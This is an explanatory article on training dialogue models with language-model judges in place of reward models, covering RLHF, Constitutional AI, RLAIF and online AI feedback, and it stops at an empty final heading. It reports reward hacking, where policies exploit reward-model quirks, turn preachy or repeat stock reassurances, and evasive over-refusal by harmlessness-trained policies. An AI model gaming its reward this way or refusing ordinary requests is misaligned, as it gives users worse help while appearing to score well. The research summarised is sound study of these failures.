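# Language-model feedback in place of a reward model for training helpful and harmless dialogue

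## Reward models and the first use of AI-written feedback

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a large amount of text. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Making it useful in conversation and keeping it from helping with crimes takes further training. Since about 2022, the usual method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network to predict which reply people will choose. They then train the dialogue model to produce replies that this network scores highly.

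The second network, the reward model, scores replies in place of people, who cannot read millions of them during training. It is expensive to build, and a dialogue model can learn to get high scores from it for bad replies. These problems have led to interest in replacing it with a language model, often a larger one, whose judgements of the replies guide training directly. In the first prominent use of AI judgements, in 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used them only to produce training data for a reward model and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

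### The standard pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example conversations with good replies and trains the model to reproduce them. The resulting model answers in roughly the right manner and is the starting point for all later stages. From here on, the dialogue model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Some developers skip SFT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started reinforcement learning from a model they had trained only to behave as if a set of example dialogues always preceded the conversation.

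Next the developer collects preference pairs. The model generates two replies to a prompt $x$, and a person marks the better one. The winning reply is $y_w$ and the losing reply is $y_l$.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is normally a language model with a changed output layer, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Nobody ever tells it what the number should be. The link between numbers and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of 1950s statistics for ranking things from paired comparisons, which sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the pairwise loss

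$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set. The loss is small when the winners score well above the losers. Only differences between scores mean anything: a gap of zero predicts a coin toss, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

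Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own replies, and it grows as the policy writes replies that are unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. This second term, the KL penalty, is meant to keep the policy from producing strange text that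 happens to score well.

The penalty's practical effect depends on $\beta$. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 of a reward point. A response that scores 0.1 higher than another is predicted to be preferred 52.5% of the time, rather than 50%. They noted that the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

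Three training algorithms come up constantly in this literature.

Bai and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI introduced in 2017. PPO trains the policy alongside a value model, a network that estimates at each token how much reward to expect. It makes tokens more likely when the result exceeds that estimate and less likely when the result falls short. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy.

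Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Stanford researchers in 2023, uses the known best solution to the objective above, in which the reward of a reply equals $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the pairwise loss cancels the prompt term and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO therefore needs no reward model, but a person or a model still has to label the pairs.

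Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, keeps reinforcement learning but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of replies to each prompt, and training favours each reply according to how far its reward is above the group's average. This difference is usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards can come from a reward model, a judge or an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass.

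The full PPO version therefore requires a lot of data, training and memory. A developer has to collect example replies for SFT, tens of thousands of preference pairs, and a separate set of prompts for the reinforcement learning. The developer trains an SFT model, then a reward model, then a policy and a value model together. During the last stage, memory has to hold four networks: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the value model. The largest models in the Anthropic experiments had 52 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one network of that size takes about 104 gigabytes and four take over 400, before counting the extra working memory for the two still being trained. Developers reduce this by sharing weights between the policy and the value model, or by using a small reward model. Bai and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant from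 the same year, had no reward model larger than 6 billion parameters.

### The HH dataset

The same Anthropic project produced the HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, preference data that much later work on dialogue relies on. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn chose between two replies. Those on the helpfulness task asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, which later caused problems. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, collected over three rounds, and about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

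Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and relied on the crowdworkers' intuitions, so the labels are noisy. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Agreement with labels like these is therefore an imperfect measure of how well an AI judge performs.

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the dataset also conflict. Refusing is the safest reply to almost any delicate question, but it is rarely helpful, and fully complying with someone who asks how to poison a person would be harmful. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both worked better, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. The policies still had problems; for example, early ones recommended therapy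 whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Their explanation is persuasive. To score well on a harmful prompt, a policy needs only to recognise it and produce something like "I can't answer that", which is far easier to learn than being useful. Because the workers had picked the worse reply at each turn, the conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained almost no examples of a good response to somebody with bad intentions. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining its objection and perhaps talking the person out of the harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

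### Why reward models go stale

A reward model learns from replies that some earlier model wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy until its replies score higher than most of those in the reward model's training data, so the scores become extrapolations. Where these scores are too high, training will push the policy toward the overrated replies. The result is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the replies don't improve.

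Bai and colleagues tested whether policies exploit their reward model by splitting the comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policies higher than the other did, which means the policies were exploiting quirks of that model. With larger reward models, the scores diverged later. If anything, the test understates the problem, because two networks trained on data from the same source can make the same errors, as the researchers acknowledge. When crowdworkers compared the policies directly, the policies had improved less than the reward model had predicted.

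Another cause is that good replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model picked the workers' choice 74% of the time on replies from the earliest models, 70% on replies that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning, the kind of replies produced by the end of training.

To remedy this, the team spent about five weeks having crowdworkers compare replies from its newest policies, adding these comparisons to the old ones, and retraining the reward models and policies roughly every week. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained policies using two helpfulness datasets of equal size, one from the earliest models only and one an even mixture of all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The comparisons therefore need to include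 replies from recent policies, which requires a standing workforce when humans do the labelling. A language model used as a judge, without any training on an earlier policy's replies, has no such dataset to keep up to date. This is a large part of its appeal, although it introduces its own biases.

### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic next addressed both the evasive refusals and the cost of labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People would supply a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, and a language model would provide the rest of the supervision. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

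The supervised stage starts from an assistant that RLHF has already made helpful and that has had no harmlessness training. The procedure for each harmful prompt is simple:

1. The assistant generates a reply, which is usually harmful.
2. An instruction based on one of 16 principles, drawn at random, asks it to criticise that reply.
3. A further instruction asks it to rewrite the reply in light of the criticism.
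4. The last two steps repeat with new principles, for four revisions in all.

In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first reply recommends an app, the critique points out the invasion of privacy, and the revision advises against the idea. The researchers repeated this process on 182,831 prompts; people had written 42,496 of them and a language model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful assistant's replies to ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

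The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made little further difference. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one sample about shoplifting, the model's fourth critique was that talk of illegality would be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Asking for a revision without a critique first gave worse results in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones, so at 52 billion parameters the text of the critique seems to have contributed little to harmlessness. The team kept the critiques mainly because they make the process easier to inspect.

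In the reinforcement learning stage, the model from the first stage generates two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the judge, receives the conversation, both replies and one principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better. Under one principle, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In the main version, the judge is a plain pretrained model with a few examples in its prompt.

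Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could pick the better of two replies. They used 438 pairs with a known better answer, about half of them newly written because models already got well over 90% of the older ones right. Larger models did considerably better when they reasoned in writing before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. The best models came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match those reward models.

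The training used the judge's probabilities rather than its bare choice. If the judge puts a probability $p$ on reply A, the pairwise loss becomes

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_A)-r_\phi(x,y_B),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. A confident judgement teaches the reward model a wide gap between the two replies and a hesitant one teaches a narrow gap. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 and 1. Chain of thought upset the arrangement, because the written reasoning usually ended by naming a winner and so pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. Policies trained on such labels drifted towards extreme replies. The fix was crude: the researchers forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. With a target of 60% the ideal gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4 of a reward point, so no single judgement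 could push two replies far apart.

Anthropic combined the 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and used them to train an ordinary reward model, which it calls a "preference model". It then ran reinforcement learning against that model as before. The method replaced only the human labels for harm and still relied on a reward model.

#### Results

In open-ended conversations, crowdworkers chose between replies from two models at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. They found the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the models trained with human feedback, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Chain of thought in the judge made the policy slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful. The constitutional models were also virtually never evasive, which had been one of the main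 goals.

The comparison with human feedback is imperfect because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. In this test, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The model trained on human feedback used labels from the earlier project, whose instructions did not include this preference and, the researchers think, probably rewarded evasiveness. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well. The experiment does show that a developer could change the target by rewriting a few sentences, while the older method would have required tens of thousands of new labels.

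A different measure, which did not use the new instruction, gave results in the same direction for both methods. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ratings of how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to replies to 64 held-out prompts. By that score, the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness and the two constitutional policies became less harmful during training, while the helpful-only policy became more harmful.

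The reward model was still as exploitable as any other. With too much training, the policies turned preachy, scolded users, or added the same reassurance to most replies, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles for the labels instead of just one. Both changes improve the labels, but the policy still trains against a fixed network that learned from older replies.

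Anthropic has since moved on from the 2022 recipe but kept its parts. In January 2026 it wrote that Claude uses a new, much longer constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) still mentions a preference model for RLHF, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers.

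### Three claims that people run together

"AI feedback instead of a reward model" can mean several things, and descriptions of the field often slide between them.

One claim is that the labels come from an AI instead of human labellers, which saves time and money. This claim does not cover how the labels are then used. Constitutional AI makes it only for harmlessness.

A separate claim is that no reward model is trained. This removes a network from the pipeline and avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less reliable as the policy changes. DPO on human preference pairs fits this description without using an AI judge. Direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) also fits. It uses a language model's score for each reply as the reward, which requires running that judge throughout training.

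The most radical claim is that training uses no numerical reward and the policy learns from words instead, as in ALT (alignment with textual feedback), which places a short verdict in front of the prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a judgement, from those that keep a critique's full text to those that reduce it to a single number, which can record that a reply was bad but not why.

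| Method | Source of the labels | Separate reward model? | Numerical reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | People for helpfulness, an AI for harmlessness | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on human pairs | People | No | Only implicitly |
| Direct RLAIF | An AI | No | Yes, the judge's score |
| ALT with AI verdicts | An AI | No | No |

DPO is hard to classify in the last column. It computes no reward during training, but its loss is derived by assuming that one exists, and the trained policy's probabilities imply a score for every reply.

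## Scores from a language model used directly as reward

Anthropic's experiments did not settle whether AI labels are as good as human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) compared the two more closely, on helpfulness as well as harmlessness. They also tried direct RLAIF, which removes the reward model and uses the judge's scores as the reward. It did at least as well as RLAIF with a reward model, but they ran only a few tests of it and none on harmlessness.

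### AI labels with a reward model

The researchers trained policies for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The dialogue data came from the HH dataset. Every policy and reward model started from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version of a Google language model. The main judge was PaLM 2 L, the large version, which Google had trained to follow instructions but not to evaluate replies.

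For each preference pair, the researchers gave the judge the context and both replies, asked it to answer "1" or "2", and recorded the probabilities of these two tokens instead of the answer itself. They ran the judge again with the replies swapped and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position. They trained a reward model on these soft labels, much as in Constitutional AI, and then trained the policy against it with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. They trained another policy the same way using the original human labels.

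For each prompt, three human raters then ranked the policies' replies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won. "Same-size RLAIF" replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy.

| Comparison | Summarisation | Summarisation, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% |
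| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Same-size RLAIF over SFT | 68% | 59% | no test |
| Direct RLAIF over SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| Direct RLAIF over same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% | no test |

Policies trained on AI labels and on human labels were about equally good, but much of their lead over SFT on summarisation came from length. Their summaries averaged a little over 160 characters, against 132 for SFT, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to predict the result for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of the lead. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment is rough, but it affects both kinds of label equally.

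On harmless dialogue, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful, since many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The 88% comes from the version with a large judge and a trained reward model, though people often cite it as a result for AI feedback in general. It is unclear why AI labels did better here, but noise in the HH dataset's human labels may be part of the reason.

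Training the reward model on both AI and human labels did not help. The resulting policy beat SFT on summarisation 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Judge agreement by prompt and size

Lee and colleagues also measured how often the judge picked the reply that people had picked. They varied the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, and whether the judge reasoned in writing before answering. These are some of the results for PaLM 2 L:

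| Prompt | Summarisation | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instruction, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task beat the short instruction by less than three percentage points. Examples helped only on harmlessness, and adding eight to the detailed prompt lowered agreement on summarisation to 69.8%. Sampling the reasoning sixteen times and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement.

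The size of the judge affected agreement with human labels far more. On summarisation, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. Two people labelling the same summaries agree 73–77% of the time, so the large judge looks about as reliable as a person. This comparison probably overstates its reliability, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident.

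AI labels that agree more often with people's choices seem to produce a better policy, although the evidence is thin. The researchers trained one summarisation policy with labels that matched people's choices 76.1% of the time and another with labels that matched 78.0%, and raters preferred the second in 59% of comparisons. But the second policy's reward model was less accurate, picking people's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the first policy's reward model. Reward models trained on human labels were also more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, yet their policies were no better. A reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in training.

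### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF needs no preference pairs, and its judge can't go stale in the way a reward model does. The prompt tells the judge that it is an expert rater and asks for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". For dialogue, the scale runs from useless and dishonest to perfectly helpful and honest. The prompt ends with "SCORE:", so the judge's next token is the score, with no reasoning first. The researchers take the probability of each possible score, scale these probabilities so that they sum to 1, and compute the average:

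$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge assigns a reply probabilities of 20% for a score of 6, 50% for 7 and 30% for 8. The reply's score is $0.2\times6+0.5\times7+0.3\times8=7.1$. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is $2\times(7.1-1)/9-1$, or about 0.36.

The judge was PaLM 2 XS, a model no larger than the policy, chosen to save computing power. Direct RLAIF still beat SFT 74% of the time on summarisation and 66% on helpful dialogue. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved using only scores from the model it started as. This is plausible because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

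The most informative comparison is with same-size RLAIF, which used the same small judge to label data for a reward model. Raters preferred direct RLAIF in 60% of cases, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes outdated during training.

The result may also be due to a change in the judge's task, because the experiment did more than remove the reward model. The judge compared two summaries in one version and scored a single summary in the other. PaLM 2 XS was bad at comparisons, with 62.7% agreement and a strong tendency to favour one position, but it may be better at scoring. Separating these effects would require training a reward model on the judge's 1-to-10 scores, which the researchers did not do.

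Later evidence makes this explanation more plausible. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the same preference pairs and had them either score each reply separately or choose between the two. The models' scores matched human preferences more often than their choices did in all 28 comparisons with reported results, across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap ranged from tiny to very large. On harmlessness, GPT-4's scores matched human preferences 79% of the time and its choices only 56%. Order bias probably explains part of the gap, since the researchers averaged the agreement over both orders of the replies instead of combining the two answers into one choice.

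Raters never compared the direct version with RLHF or with the large-judge version, so its 74%, against 73% for RLHF and 71% for the large-judge version, is only suggestive evidence that it does better. No policy was trained on direct scores from a judge larger than itself, although most developers would want that set-up.

### Why the average score works better than the top one

A simpler method would be to use the score to which the judge gives the highest probability, but this discards much of the information in the distribution. For example, a second reply might have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% on scores of 6, 7 and 8. The most likely score is 7 for both replies, but the average is 7.1 for the first and 7.3 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that many different distributions share the same most likely score, whereas the average also reflects the judge's uncertainty.

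Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average score with the most likely score on two standard sets of human preferences, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores of the two replies tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. The average was higher for the right reply in about 70% of those ties, so it reflected a preference that was lost when only the most likely score was used.

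Asking for written reasoning removes much of this benefit. After writing out its reasoning, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, the same effect that caused problems with Anthropic's labels. When Wang and colleagues had judges score single replies without reasoning first, the accuracy of the average score rose by 6.5 percentage points on one of the two datasets, while the accuracy of the most probable score rose by only 1.4. This supports the decision to have the PaLM 2 judge give its score immediately. The result may not hold for newer models trained specifically to reason.

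Tied scores do more damage in training than in evaluation. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every reply scores 8, because no reply beats the average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers training that adds a judge's score to an automatic check of the answer. If the judge's score is nearly constant, the training is effectively the same as using the automatic check alone. A reward model trained to tell good answers from damaged versions of the same answers still separates them.

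Judges do bunch their scores in practice. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which used a reinforcement learning task with a known reward, the stronger of two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the pairs it had to separate were ties. Direct comparisons were more accurate than scores in that task, but He and colleagues found the opposite. Neither format seems to be always better, and single-number scores seem to work worst when the judge uses only the ends of the scale.

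A finer scale can help even when it makes the judge less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked replies against written criteria. The judge either marked each criterion true or false, or gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, ratings produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than that judge's true-or-false answers. Most gains were only about one or two points out of 100.

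### Direct scores for harmlessness

He et al. later tested direct scores on harmlessness, which the Google study had not done. They trained policies on the HH harmlessness data with several algorithms, some learning from a judge's scores and others from its choices. GPT-4-Turbo compared the policies' replies with reference replies. The score-based policies won 82–86% of the time and the choice-based ones 84–85%, so direct scores worked but had no clear advantage.

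These policies wrote worryingly short replies, averaging between about 30 and 50 characters, roughly the length of a curt refusal. Rewarding harmlessness alone may have made them evasive, like the early Anthropic policies. A policy trained with DPO on a fixed dataset wrote replies of about 115 characters and won 78% of the time. The two Llama-3 judges gave so many invalid answers on the harmlessness data, because of their own safety training, that the researchers could not report a figure for them.

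Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, dealt with evasiveness by using different rewards for different prompts. Their judge, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and no text. On a harmful prompt, the reward is $1-p_{\text{harm}}$, where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability that the reply meaningfully helps to cause harm. On ordinary prompts, the reward is

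$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4}-p_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 4 and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is the probability that the reply declines or deflects the request. The helpfulness part is an average over possible scores, as in direct RLAIF. With these rewards, the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

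Using probabilities as rewards was also safer than using yes-or-no rewards. Lee, Moon and colleagues knew from a test set with human labels that Jev confidently passed some harmful replies as safe (30 of 267) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. When they trained on the probability, the rate of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. When they rounded the probability to 0 or 1, that rate rose in both runs. Their main measurements relied on another AI classifier to decide which replies were harmful, so they would miss harm that neither model detects.

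This is good evidence that a developer can train for harmlessness without building a reward model. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose language models as judges, because Jev's makers built it for this kind of decision.

### Quality, speed and cost

Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers two calls per pair, each with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning. The human figure is based on Google's labelling service rates for reading 304 words. The estimates exclude the costs of training the human labellers and setting up the AI judge.

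This elevenfold saving applies to labels for a reward model, which a developer buys only once. Direct RLAIF calls the judge for every reply the policy generates during training. The summarisation dataset has about 92,000 preference pairs, so labelling each pair in both orders takes about 184,000 judgements. The policy trained for eight epochs on roughly 117,000 posts. If it generated one summary per post in each epoch, direct RLAIF required over 900,000 judgements.

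The cost depends on the judge. A judge that only supplies the probabilities for one score processes the prompt and reply once, as a reward model does. The small PaLM 2 judge was the same size as the reward models, so its calls should have cost about the same. Jev is cheaper still, at about $2 to judge the 76,800 replies in a training run. Costs rise when the judge is much larger than the policy or writes out its reasoning.

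Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues at the University of Oslo (2025) used direct RLAIF in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* because they wanted a Norwegian assistant and assumed that they would have no Norwegian preference data to train a reward model on. Their judge wrote an assessment ending in a score. Each training step required 1,024 assessments, and the judge used most of the computing resources. Native speakers found the resulting policy more fluent than one fine-tuned on machine-translated replies in 67.5% of comparisons, and more fluent than the judge in 92%. Judges from 8 to 123 billion parameters produced almost equally fluent policies. The prompt did not include fluency as a criterion, so a larger judge could still have improved the replies in other ways.

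If a developer can train a reward model, whether that works better than prompting a judge directly depends on how large a judge the developer can use. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 preference pairs. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, was right 82.4% of the time. An ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4o's labels, was right 70.3% of the time, and the paper's improved training method raised this to 79.5%. The same 3-billion-parameter model was right only 57.3% of the time when prompted as a judge. A reward model is therefore less accurate than a strong judge, but much more accurate than a small model prompted as a judge.

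Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in training. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an unchanged 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict GPT-4o's judgements of whether a reply met a written criterion. When the classifier supplied the reward for a science-answering policy, the policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a prompted 8-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. This may not conflict with the Google result, where the direct judge beat the reward model, because that reward model learned from a judge of its own size, whereas this classifier learned from a much stronger model.

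Another drawback is that a large judge needs a lot of memory. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares judge rewards with CALIF, a method that computes its reward without a judge. One judge had 30 billion parameters, while the larger policy had 8 billion. CALIF beat both judge versions on 10 of 11 measures for that policy and 7 of 11 for a smaller one. Judge rewards usually did better on response quality, which the evaluation measured with the same prompt that the judge used in training. Some developers put more resources into the judge instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that reasons before it gives a reward, which brings back the training stage that direct RLAIF removed.

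#### Calling the judge only when the reward model is uncertain

A hybrid can get much of a strong judge's accuracy with fewer calls. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters that reads two replies and predicts the difference in quality, $p$. It also gives an uncertainty, $u$, which grows as the pair becomes less like its training data. The system then uses

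$$\tilde p(x,y_i,y_j)=\begin{cases}p(x,y_i,y_j) & \text{if } u\le \bar u,\\ J(x,y_i,y_j) & \text{if } u>\bar u,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar u$ is a threshold that the developer sets and $J$ is the verdict of the judge, DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. The verdict can be a win for either reply or a tie.

The uncertainty measure leaves out pairs that are hard only because the two replies are about equally good. The judge would have little to add there. Results on RewardBench were as follows:

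| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

The judge was five percentage points more accurate than the reward model but took ten times as long. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, the reward model scored 68.0% and the judge 88.1%. Many RM-Bench pairs contain a correct reply in a plain style and a wrong one in an attractive style, and on the hardest of these the reward model did worse than chance. Sending 44% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random.

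The policy wrote four replies to each training prompt, and each reply's reward came from the predicted differences between it and the other three. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting model had a win rate of 24.5%. Training with the reward model alone raised it to 28.1%, and sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%. Sending about as many randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. These are modest gains for more than 21,000 calls to a very large model. Xu and colleagues considered it impractical to use the judge for every pair during training, so it is unknown how much better a policy trained only on the judge's verdicts would have been.

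## A language model choosing between two replies during training

A large language model can judge every pair of replies during training if it does not have to write out its reasoning. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, trained policies this way in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Their judge only chooses the better of two replies that the policy has just written, and they immediately update the policy on that choice with a DPO-type loss. The method, online AI feedback, needs no reward model, value model or stored preference data.

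### The training loop

Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two replies to each of 128 prompts.
2. The judge compares each pair in both orders, as in RLAIF, and the reply with the higher average probability wins.
3. The DPO loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the winner and the loser, relative to the starting model.
4. The updated policy writes new replies to the next prompts.

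At step $t$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y_w,y_l;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair and the judge decides which of $y_1$ and $y_2$ becomes the winner $y_w$. Ordinary "offline" DPO uses the same $\ell$, but its pairs come from a fixed dataset that some other model wrote. In the online version the replies and the judge's choice also depend on $\theta$, and the researchers ignore this when they compute the gradient. They treat each fresh pair as if it were ordinary data, which keeps the update as simple as in offline DPO.

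The replies in a fixed dataset may be unlike anything the policy would write, even at the start, and the mismatch grows as training changes the policy. Suppose the dataset contrasts rude replies with polite ones. A policy that is already polite has little to learn from these pairs, and if it has begun to pad its answers, none of the pairs discourages padding. Pairs sampled from the current policy contain the mistakes it is making now.

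Guo and colleagues tested whether the mismatch is real by giving GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, its own summaries and summaries from PaLM 2-S. It assigned much lower probabilities to the PaLM summaries. The mismatch also affected training on Reddit summaries, where offline DPO's win rate over the SFT model began to fall sharply at about step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after step 4,000.

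### Human evaluations

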